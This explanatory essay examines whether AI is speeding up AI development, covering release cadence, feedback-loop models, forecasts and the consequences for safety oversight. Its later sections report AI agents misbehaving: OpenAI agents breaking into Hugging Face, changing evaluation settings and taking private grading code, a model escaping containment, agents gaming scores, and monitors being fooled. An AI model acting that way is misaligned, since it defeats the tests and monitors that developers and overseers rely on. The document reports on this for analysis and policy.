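New models now follow one another quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind cited Gemini versions only weeks apart as a sign that the feedback loop was starting.

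Short intervals between model releases don't show that each model takes less time to make. A company that needs six months per model but starts a new one every two months will release one every two months. It can also split a single advance into several releases, or sell different sizes of what is largely the same model, as Google does with the Gemini 4 family.

More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily, and the company switches from one release a year to one a month. The best public model then catches up with the internal one, and for a while its score rises faster than the company's research advances. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with scores interpolated between releases to reduce this effect, and still found acceleration. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the start and finish dates of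 each project.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another ixbt.com article, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to direct or contribute to them. The share that engineers could hand over entirely to agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

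DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in the monthly rate wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and investment. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

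In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped speed up development and improve performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He was using the term in its broad sense, in which people still supervise the process. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he named other causes and attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier.

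Both accounts can be true. DeepMind's index can't rule out a 30% speed-up, which many people would call a major factor. The figures on code stop in September, but Kavukcuoglu was also talking about models released in October and November. AI may also have done a large share of the work without speeding up progress, if improvements had become harder to find and it would otherwise have slowed.

Kavukcuoglu's claim and the October report conflict if he meant that self-improvement was the main reason for Argon's above-trend score. On that point, the report deserves more weight because it is based partly on measurements, whereas he gave no details of how Google uses the technique. He also has to justify up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026 to Alphabet's investors.

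### Other reasons models might improve faster

Training compute has grown for years, so it can explain faster progress only if its growth has also sped up. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump to Claude Mythos. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration since October 2025, but its published finding doesn't rule out a contribution from experimental compute.

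A company that hires more researchers can test and build more at once. METR saw Anthropic's headcount figures, but outsiders can't compare them with the change in pace.

The break that Epoch AI found coincides with heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute per answer. People could have made these changes without AI's help, and part of the gain may be temporary. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute, a company can increase it tenfold by using 9% more compute in total. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much compute in total.

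Most benchmarks consist of the same kind of checkable tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. Models could therefore improve twice as fast on a benchmark index while improving much less at choosing experiments or judging results. The speed-up would be real for some abilities, but it would be a poor measure of how much more the next model can contribute to research.

### Figures that would separate the causes

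Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and inference. An example shows why this matters. Suppose a company's research pace has doubled while its staff has grown by 30%, and that pace depends on labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ as

$$\text{pace} = L^{1/3} K^{2/3}$$

which gives compute the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. If experimental compute has also doubled, chips and hiring explain a 1.73-fold increase, and AI would have to make each researcher only 1.5 times as productive to account for the rest. If experimental compute hasn't grown, AI would have to make each researcher 6.2 times as productive. The example ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would raise both figures.

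Companies would also need to publish unreleased models' scores on tasks they had kept out of training, with the date each model finished training. Some of those tasks should require research judgement, with experts grading the results. OpenAI supports requiring AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and already reports separately on the inputs to its research, the process and the resulting models.

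The most direct test would be to take agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their progress with that of the other teams. Companies would lose a lot of work during the test if OpenAI's staff are right that agents are worth 40% of a team.

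## What it would take for progress to keep accelerating

For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each improvement in AI has to make the next one arrive sooner. AI might instead double the pace of progress once, with no further acceleration, much as a faster machine raises a factory's output without making the next machine arrive sooner. A company could therefore know exactly how much AI speeds up its research today without knowing whether the speed-up will grow.

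Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate that AI doesn't yet meet it. The estimate is rough and averages over a period when AI's contribution grew quickly.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, a simple version is

$$g = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

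where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $g$ is its growth rate and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Suppose both exponents are 1 and research effort never changes. Then each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate halves. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes two and the one after that four. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company would have to double its research effort every year.

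Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that progress would slow if a fixed number of people did all the research. But a company with capable AI can increase its research effort without hiring anyone, because each improvement in the algorithms also improves the AI systems that do its research.

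### Three ways the race can go

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show how progress depends on both the growing capacity for research and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A company has fully automated its research, and its chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. After the next doubling, they can run four. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how many papers each doubling takes.

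| Papers needed for each doubling | First three doublings | Time they take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | 2, 6 and 18 papers | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Progress slows |
| Twice as many | 2, 4 and 8 papers | 2, 2 and 2 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3 and 4.5 papers | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so progress accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, which is physically impossible. As real software approached some limit, further improvements would become much harder to find.

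Eth and Davidson define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. In their model, each software doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If $r$ is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If $r$ is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even in the first case, where progress slows, software improves about 30-fold in under a year, so progress can be very fast even if it doesn't sustain its pace.

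### The condition for acceleration

The toy example assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for people and experiments as well, so they need to know how strongly research responds to better AI. They break the feedback loop into three links:

- **Return to research, $r$.** This is $\lambda/\beta$ in Jones's model, the strength of research effort relative to the growing difficulty of ideas.
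- **Response of research effort to capability, $u$.** If AI capability rises by 1%, research effort rises by $u$%.
- **Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, $c$.** If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by $c$%.

Each of these percentages is an elasticity. With staff and chips fixed, capability is proportional to $A^{c}$ and research effort to $A^{uc}$. Putting this into Jones's model gives

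$$g \propto \frac{A^{\lambda u c}}{A^{\beta}} = A^{\lambda u c - \beta}$$

The growth rate rises with efficiency only if the exponent is positive, which means $\lambda u c > \beta$. Dividing both sides by $\beta$ gives the condition

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

The strength of the feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its three links. If the product is below 1, progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. One weak link can keep the product below 1 even if the other two are strong.

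### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ from past growth. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have risen just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both tripled each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1.

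Capability is measured as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so $u$ is roughly the proportional increase in research effort for each ECI point. The value of $c$ is estimated at about 6.5, meaning that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because if the points were half as large, $c$ would double and $u$ would halve.

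With these values, the loop sustains itself if $u$ exceeds $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence points to a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's research staff have since estimated a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

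$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% a point. The strength of the loop is then $1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5$, or about 0.56 before rounding. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise research effort nearly twelvefold.

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot while companies keep adding people and chips. At a strength of 0.56, every percentage point of growth in efficiency produces another 0.56 points through better AI research, which produces a further 0.31 points, and so on. The total approaches $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3 times the growth that people and chips would produce alone. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

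### Why 0.56 could be too low or too high

The fourfold figure is a staff estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also describes people's output, whereas research effort includes experiments. The return to research is no more certain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
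|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.56 |
| AI doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| AI quadrupled researchers' output, but labour has only a one-third weight in research | 0.19 |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate that covers the whole process of making a model, including post-training. It would put the loop above the threshold, but it doesn't fit the other numbers. If training compute also grew about 4.5-fold a year, $c$ at 6.5 would imply the ECI rises about 25 points a year, but it has actually risen about 14. Lowering $c$ to match the actual rise brings the loop back down to about 0.67.

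The estimate of $c$ comes from the effect of training compute, on the assumption that a better algorithm helps in the same way as more chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

The current figure could be higher mainly because 9% is an average. Suppose research productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first 10 of the 16 points, then to four times its original level over the last six. The total gain would be the same, but the loop's strength over those last six points would have been about 1.06. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's contribution is rising in this way. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

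The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff estimated in October 2026 seems to match the threshold, but the gain per point is probably smaller because their newer model likely scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The calculation also leaves out a second software loop. Better inference algorithms let the same chips run more agents, which can then improve both training and inference. This could push the total above 1 even if the main loop is below 1 on its own. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop is currently weak, because agents in the NanoGPT contest gained little after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

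### How the length of a cycle limits acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. He asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next development cycle. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a better model could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further improvements get harder. If a company generates code faster than its reviewers can check it, $\chi$ drops and the loop weakens, even though the model is as capable as before.

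When $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1, an improvement grows at most by that factor in each cycle. At a value of 1.2, a small lead could grow 1.44-fold in a year with six-month cycles, or about threefold with two-month cycles. Doing more research within each cycle brings growth closer to this limit but can't push it past.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. A company could therefore improve its models very quickly while $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ stayed below 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop. Another could cross the threshold and see almost no change at first, because improvements grow very slowly when $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is just above 1. A graph of benchmark scores therefore can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold.

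Companies also learn from one another. If two companies each have a value of 0.7 from their own research and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a value of 1.1. Estimates for a single company can therefore miss industry-wide acceleration. Companies could weaken this shared loop by keeping more of their methods secret.

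### Spurts that stall

Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't have to last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. The compute costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose two processes each account for half of the initial cost. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain is 1.98-fold, and improving that process alone can never more than double overall efficiency. Progress may accelerate sharply at first, but then it returns to the speed at which people improve the other process. This is Amdahl's law applied to the efficiency of algorithms instead of the time a job takes.

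A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. For example, a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. In both cases, another spurt can begin when AI learns to improve a different part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

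### Narrow skills that accelerate alone

The core feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. A model could keep getting better at this work while its other abilities improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind narrow and the second broad.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in one year and quadruples in the next. If broad abilities respond equally strongly in both years, they improve twice as much in the second year as in the first. But if they respond only a third as strongly in the second year, because better algorithms can't make up for missing data, they improve by a third less than in the first, even though algorithmic progress has accelerated.

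Such an acceleration would be strongest in software, games and mathematics. Because programming is a large industry, it could still affect the economy, though very unevenly. It might also spread to fields where data is scarce, since an AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### Adding money to the loop

Everything so far assumes a fixed supply of chips, but better AI also earns money to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the condition. Leaving out data, their formula becomes

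$$r u c + c y + r k c y > 1$$

where $y$ is the proportional increase in a company's budget for each ECI point and $k$ is compute's share of research spending. The term $ruc$ is the core loop. The term $cy$ represents bigger budgets paying for larger training runs, and $rkcy$ represents them paying for more experiments and research agents.

With the core loop at 0.56 and $k$ at two-thirds, the total passes 1 if each ECI point raises the budget by about 4%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen about 14 points a year, or 8% per point. By this measure, revenue growth would be enough to bring the total above 1.

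But better models caused only part of that growth. Companies also gained customers through marketing and new products, and their budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. The formula also assumes that spending 1% more adds chips 1% faster, which is too optimistic while chips are in short supply.

AI has had a tiny effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If the ECI keeps rising at its present rate, that works out to about 0.02% per ECI point, which would add only 0.002 to the strength of the loop.

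Local opposition can weaken the economic loops further. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after protests, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

In March 2025, Forethought described three forms an intelligence explosion could take, depending on how much of the supply chain AI has to automate. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

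| Type | What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold ($10^{12}$) |
| Software and chip technology | Also chip research and design | Many months to adopt new technology and make the chips | 75% | $10^{18}$ |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Also all the labour of making chips | Years to build factories | 90% | $10^{23}$ |

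The percentages are rough judgements about what would happen after full automation if regulation, conflict and other human obstacles didn't interfere. Estimates of the room for growth are even less certain, especially for software.

Acceleration becomes more likely further down the table because each type includes the loops above it. Physical production also doesn't depend on finding new ideas, so doubling the number of robots roughly doubles output, or more than doubles it if the robots improve their own design.

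The delays also get longer, and Forethought's figure for chip technology may be optimistic. Most of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, for instance, are due two years after the company finished the design. A loop that depends on new chips could therefore be strong enough to accelerate progress but still take years to do so.

Forethought considers three sequences fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software alone isn't enough, and progress accelerates slowly as AI takes over chip design and production. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten hardware delays before progress slows.

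The more recent *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a model where advances in one research sector help the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on past AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Here, a singularity means that growth heads towards infinity in a finite time, so the result shows strong acceleration rather than a literal endpoint. Adding bottlenecks didn't prevent the singularity as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

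### Why the estimates disagree

Eth and Davidson looked for evidence on $r$ in areas where researchers had tracked both progress and effort. Epoch AI's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave image recognition the most weight, although its range of 0.8 to 2.4 spans the threshold.

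These figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new abilities and gains made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because historical progress had relied on growing supplies of compute. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to change whether the estimate implies that progress would keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden later estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

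Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 is much lower mainly because they assume AI does less of the research, as their return to research is nearly the same. Eth and Davidson assume that doubling software also doubles research labour, which makes $u \times c$ equal to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that product at 0.56 because people still do much of the work. With Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, the same calculation gives 0.68, which is also below the threshold. The estimates are therefore compatible with slower progress under present conditions and acceleration after full automation. They aren't fully independent, because Davidson worked on several of them and Halperin contributed to both 2026 papers.

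The more basic disagreement is about whether research effort would keep up with the number of AI researchers after full automation. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argues that if research needs both thinking and experiments, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. How long that takes depends on how well labour can replace experiments, and there is no good estimate of that.

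Trammell raises a similar objection about teamwork. Most models assume that twice as many researchers always speed up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many can work usefully in parallel, and that better tools have to raise it. The outcome then depends on how fast those tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold.
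- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and progress then stops accelerating.

Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable. AI researchers may become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and developers could eventually make them think in more varied ways than a human team does. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of when an explosion would happen, because nobody has measured how fast the limit on teamwork is rising.

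Training time could also limit progress, since even perfect researchers would have to wait if every new model took months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. They expect training time to delay acceleration but not prevent it.

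### What forecasters expect

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. Those odds look low given METR's later finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. The ECI rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, so a doubling of its pace suggests that effective compute is growing about twice as fast, a substantial part of the threefold increase. However, the finding covers one company, and the panel's question didn't require the faster growth to sustain itself.

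In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Anthropic is trying to build such systems, so Clark has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but he also has a stake in the result.

The two forecasts are about different events. Clark's 60% is for full automation, so a person could accept it while giving much lower odds to an intelligence explosion.

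In their report on the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues mention a comparison of AI research tools to spreadsheets. That comparison is consistent with a loop strength well below 1, but it would be harder to defend if each new model raised research productivity by more than the last, even after adjusting for how much its capabilities had improved.

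## What shorter development cycles mean for safety and oversight

If a company develops models twice as fast, it has half as long to test each one before that model helps build the next, even if progress never accelerates again. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its use of AI in research might improve its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and check safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely while keeping its models aligned, meaning that they act as people intend.

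### Less time to test each model

Suppose a company makes a new model every six months and spends six weeks on safety tests. If AI shortens the cycle to three months, the same tests take up about half of it instead of about a quarter. The company can delay the model, shorten the tests, or start using the model in research before finishing the tests.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is evidence that the cycle is speeding up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that this leaves less time to check each model before it contributes to the next. This does not necessarily mean that companies will test less, since AI can also speed up testing. But some tests are hard to shorten. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that some failures may appear only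 when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that writes training data or grades answers for its successor can pass on its own faults. Cheating can similarly spread between agents that share a record of their work. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. These results do not show that a dangerous flaw would survive several generations of a leading company's models.

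*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then train the next model in the false belief that it was safe. If the agents and their human colleagues simply found no solution, they would at least know that they had failed. Undetected errors could occur even without sabotage by a model secretly pursuing its own aims, because much alignment research has no clear test of success and is hard for people to supervise.

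Even a small risk per generation adds up. If each new model had a 5% chance of carrying a serious flaw past the tests, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Ten model generations take five years at one every six months, but 20 months at one every two months. The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the risks are independent.

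### Research agents with insider access

Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

Agents have also misused their access without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195*, a November newsletter, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. The incident is direct evidence that agents can tamper with the tests developers rely on, though not that they have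 tried to change a successor's goals.

Companies use AI systems to watch their AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed that month. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of them.

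The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

### A small lead that may grow

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and each doubles its pace of progress when its models reach a certain level. Once both have doubled their pace, the second company is still three months behind, but each company now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six. If the pace doubles again, three months of work will equal twelve at the original pace.

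The claim that the leader's gap over its rivals will keep widening is mostly inference. It holds only if progress keeps accelerating, and current estimates of the feedback loop's strength don't show whether it will. Rivals could also narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, which METR says could mean that Anthropic was catching up.

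Companies may hurry simply because they believe a lead will grow. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its filing for a stock-market listing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

### OpenAI's pause and where the compute went

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement-learning compute for its Astra class of models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

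In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments. Expanded monitoring increased compute use by an estimated 20% for the inference it covered. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity that caused a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

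On 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI imposed a separate restriction that required the model to run in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. About 15 of every 100 chips stopped being used for Astra-class models, but 13 of those moved to other models, so total use fell by only about 2%.

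OpenAI concludes that discussions of the pace of AI progress should also cover what happens to compute when new controls block its original use. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the same figures as evidence that a restriction achieved little, even inside a company that wanted it to work. But the restriction was meant to make Astra's training more secure, not to reduce total training. The figures also don't show how much the shift in compute slowed research, because a method tested on another model may later work on Astra.

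OpenAI paused training again after an internal research model escaped from a restricted environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. Anthropic has also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports.

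### Anthropic's threshold and METR's reviews

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's effect on its own research, and the company revised that threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI makes two years of research progress possible in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

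In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, so it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures.

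The philosopher Toby Ord puts the speed-up at only about a factor of 1.4, after allowing for a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the test scores visible. METR's estimate is too imprecise to show exactly when the speed-up passed a factor of two.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications. In making this judgement, Anthropic considered both its current pace and the models it expects to build next.

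METR also pointed out that Anthropic focused its argument in the February report on full automation and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before then.

Outside reviewers have had to accept either limited access or heavy redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In the later investigation of research speed, METR saw far more but couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

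### How much compute goes to safety

Between 13 and 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work. In AI-driven research, the safety share was about 12%, twice the overall share, so AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of the research compute.

According to Business Today, Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The figures cover only one week, so they don't show whether the share is rising. But the higher share in AI-driven research is consistent with agents already doing a good deal of safety work.

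### Agents that do alignment research

Automation could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment, according to Fortune, but many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with capabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents can correct ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

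A method's score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, and the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

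The comparison favoured the agents, because people had to submit an idea without testing and revising it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck probably raised it. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

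In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is an early example of a model helping to align a stronger one. However, the version it trained had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

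Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Deciding which unsolved problems to study requires research judgement, which AI models still lack in this field. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

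Agents are already useful for fixing known failures, but there is little evidence that they can find unknown ones. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Policy proposals

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would keep the reporting of automation figures voluntary but legally require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. They describe two bills in the US Congress that would cover models companies use only internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports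 on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Both bills were still pending in August.

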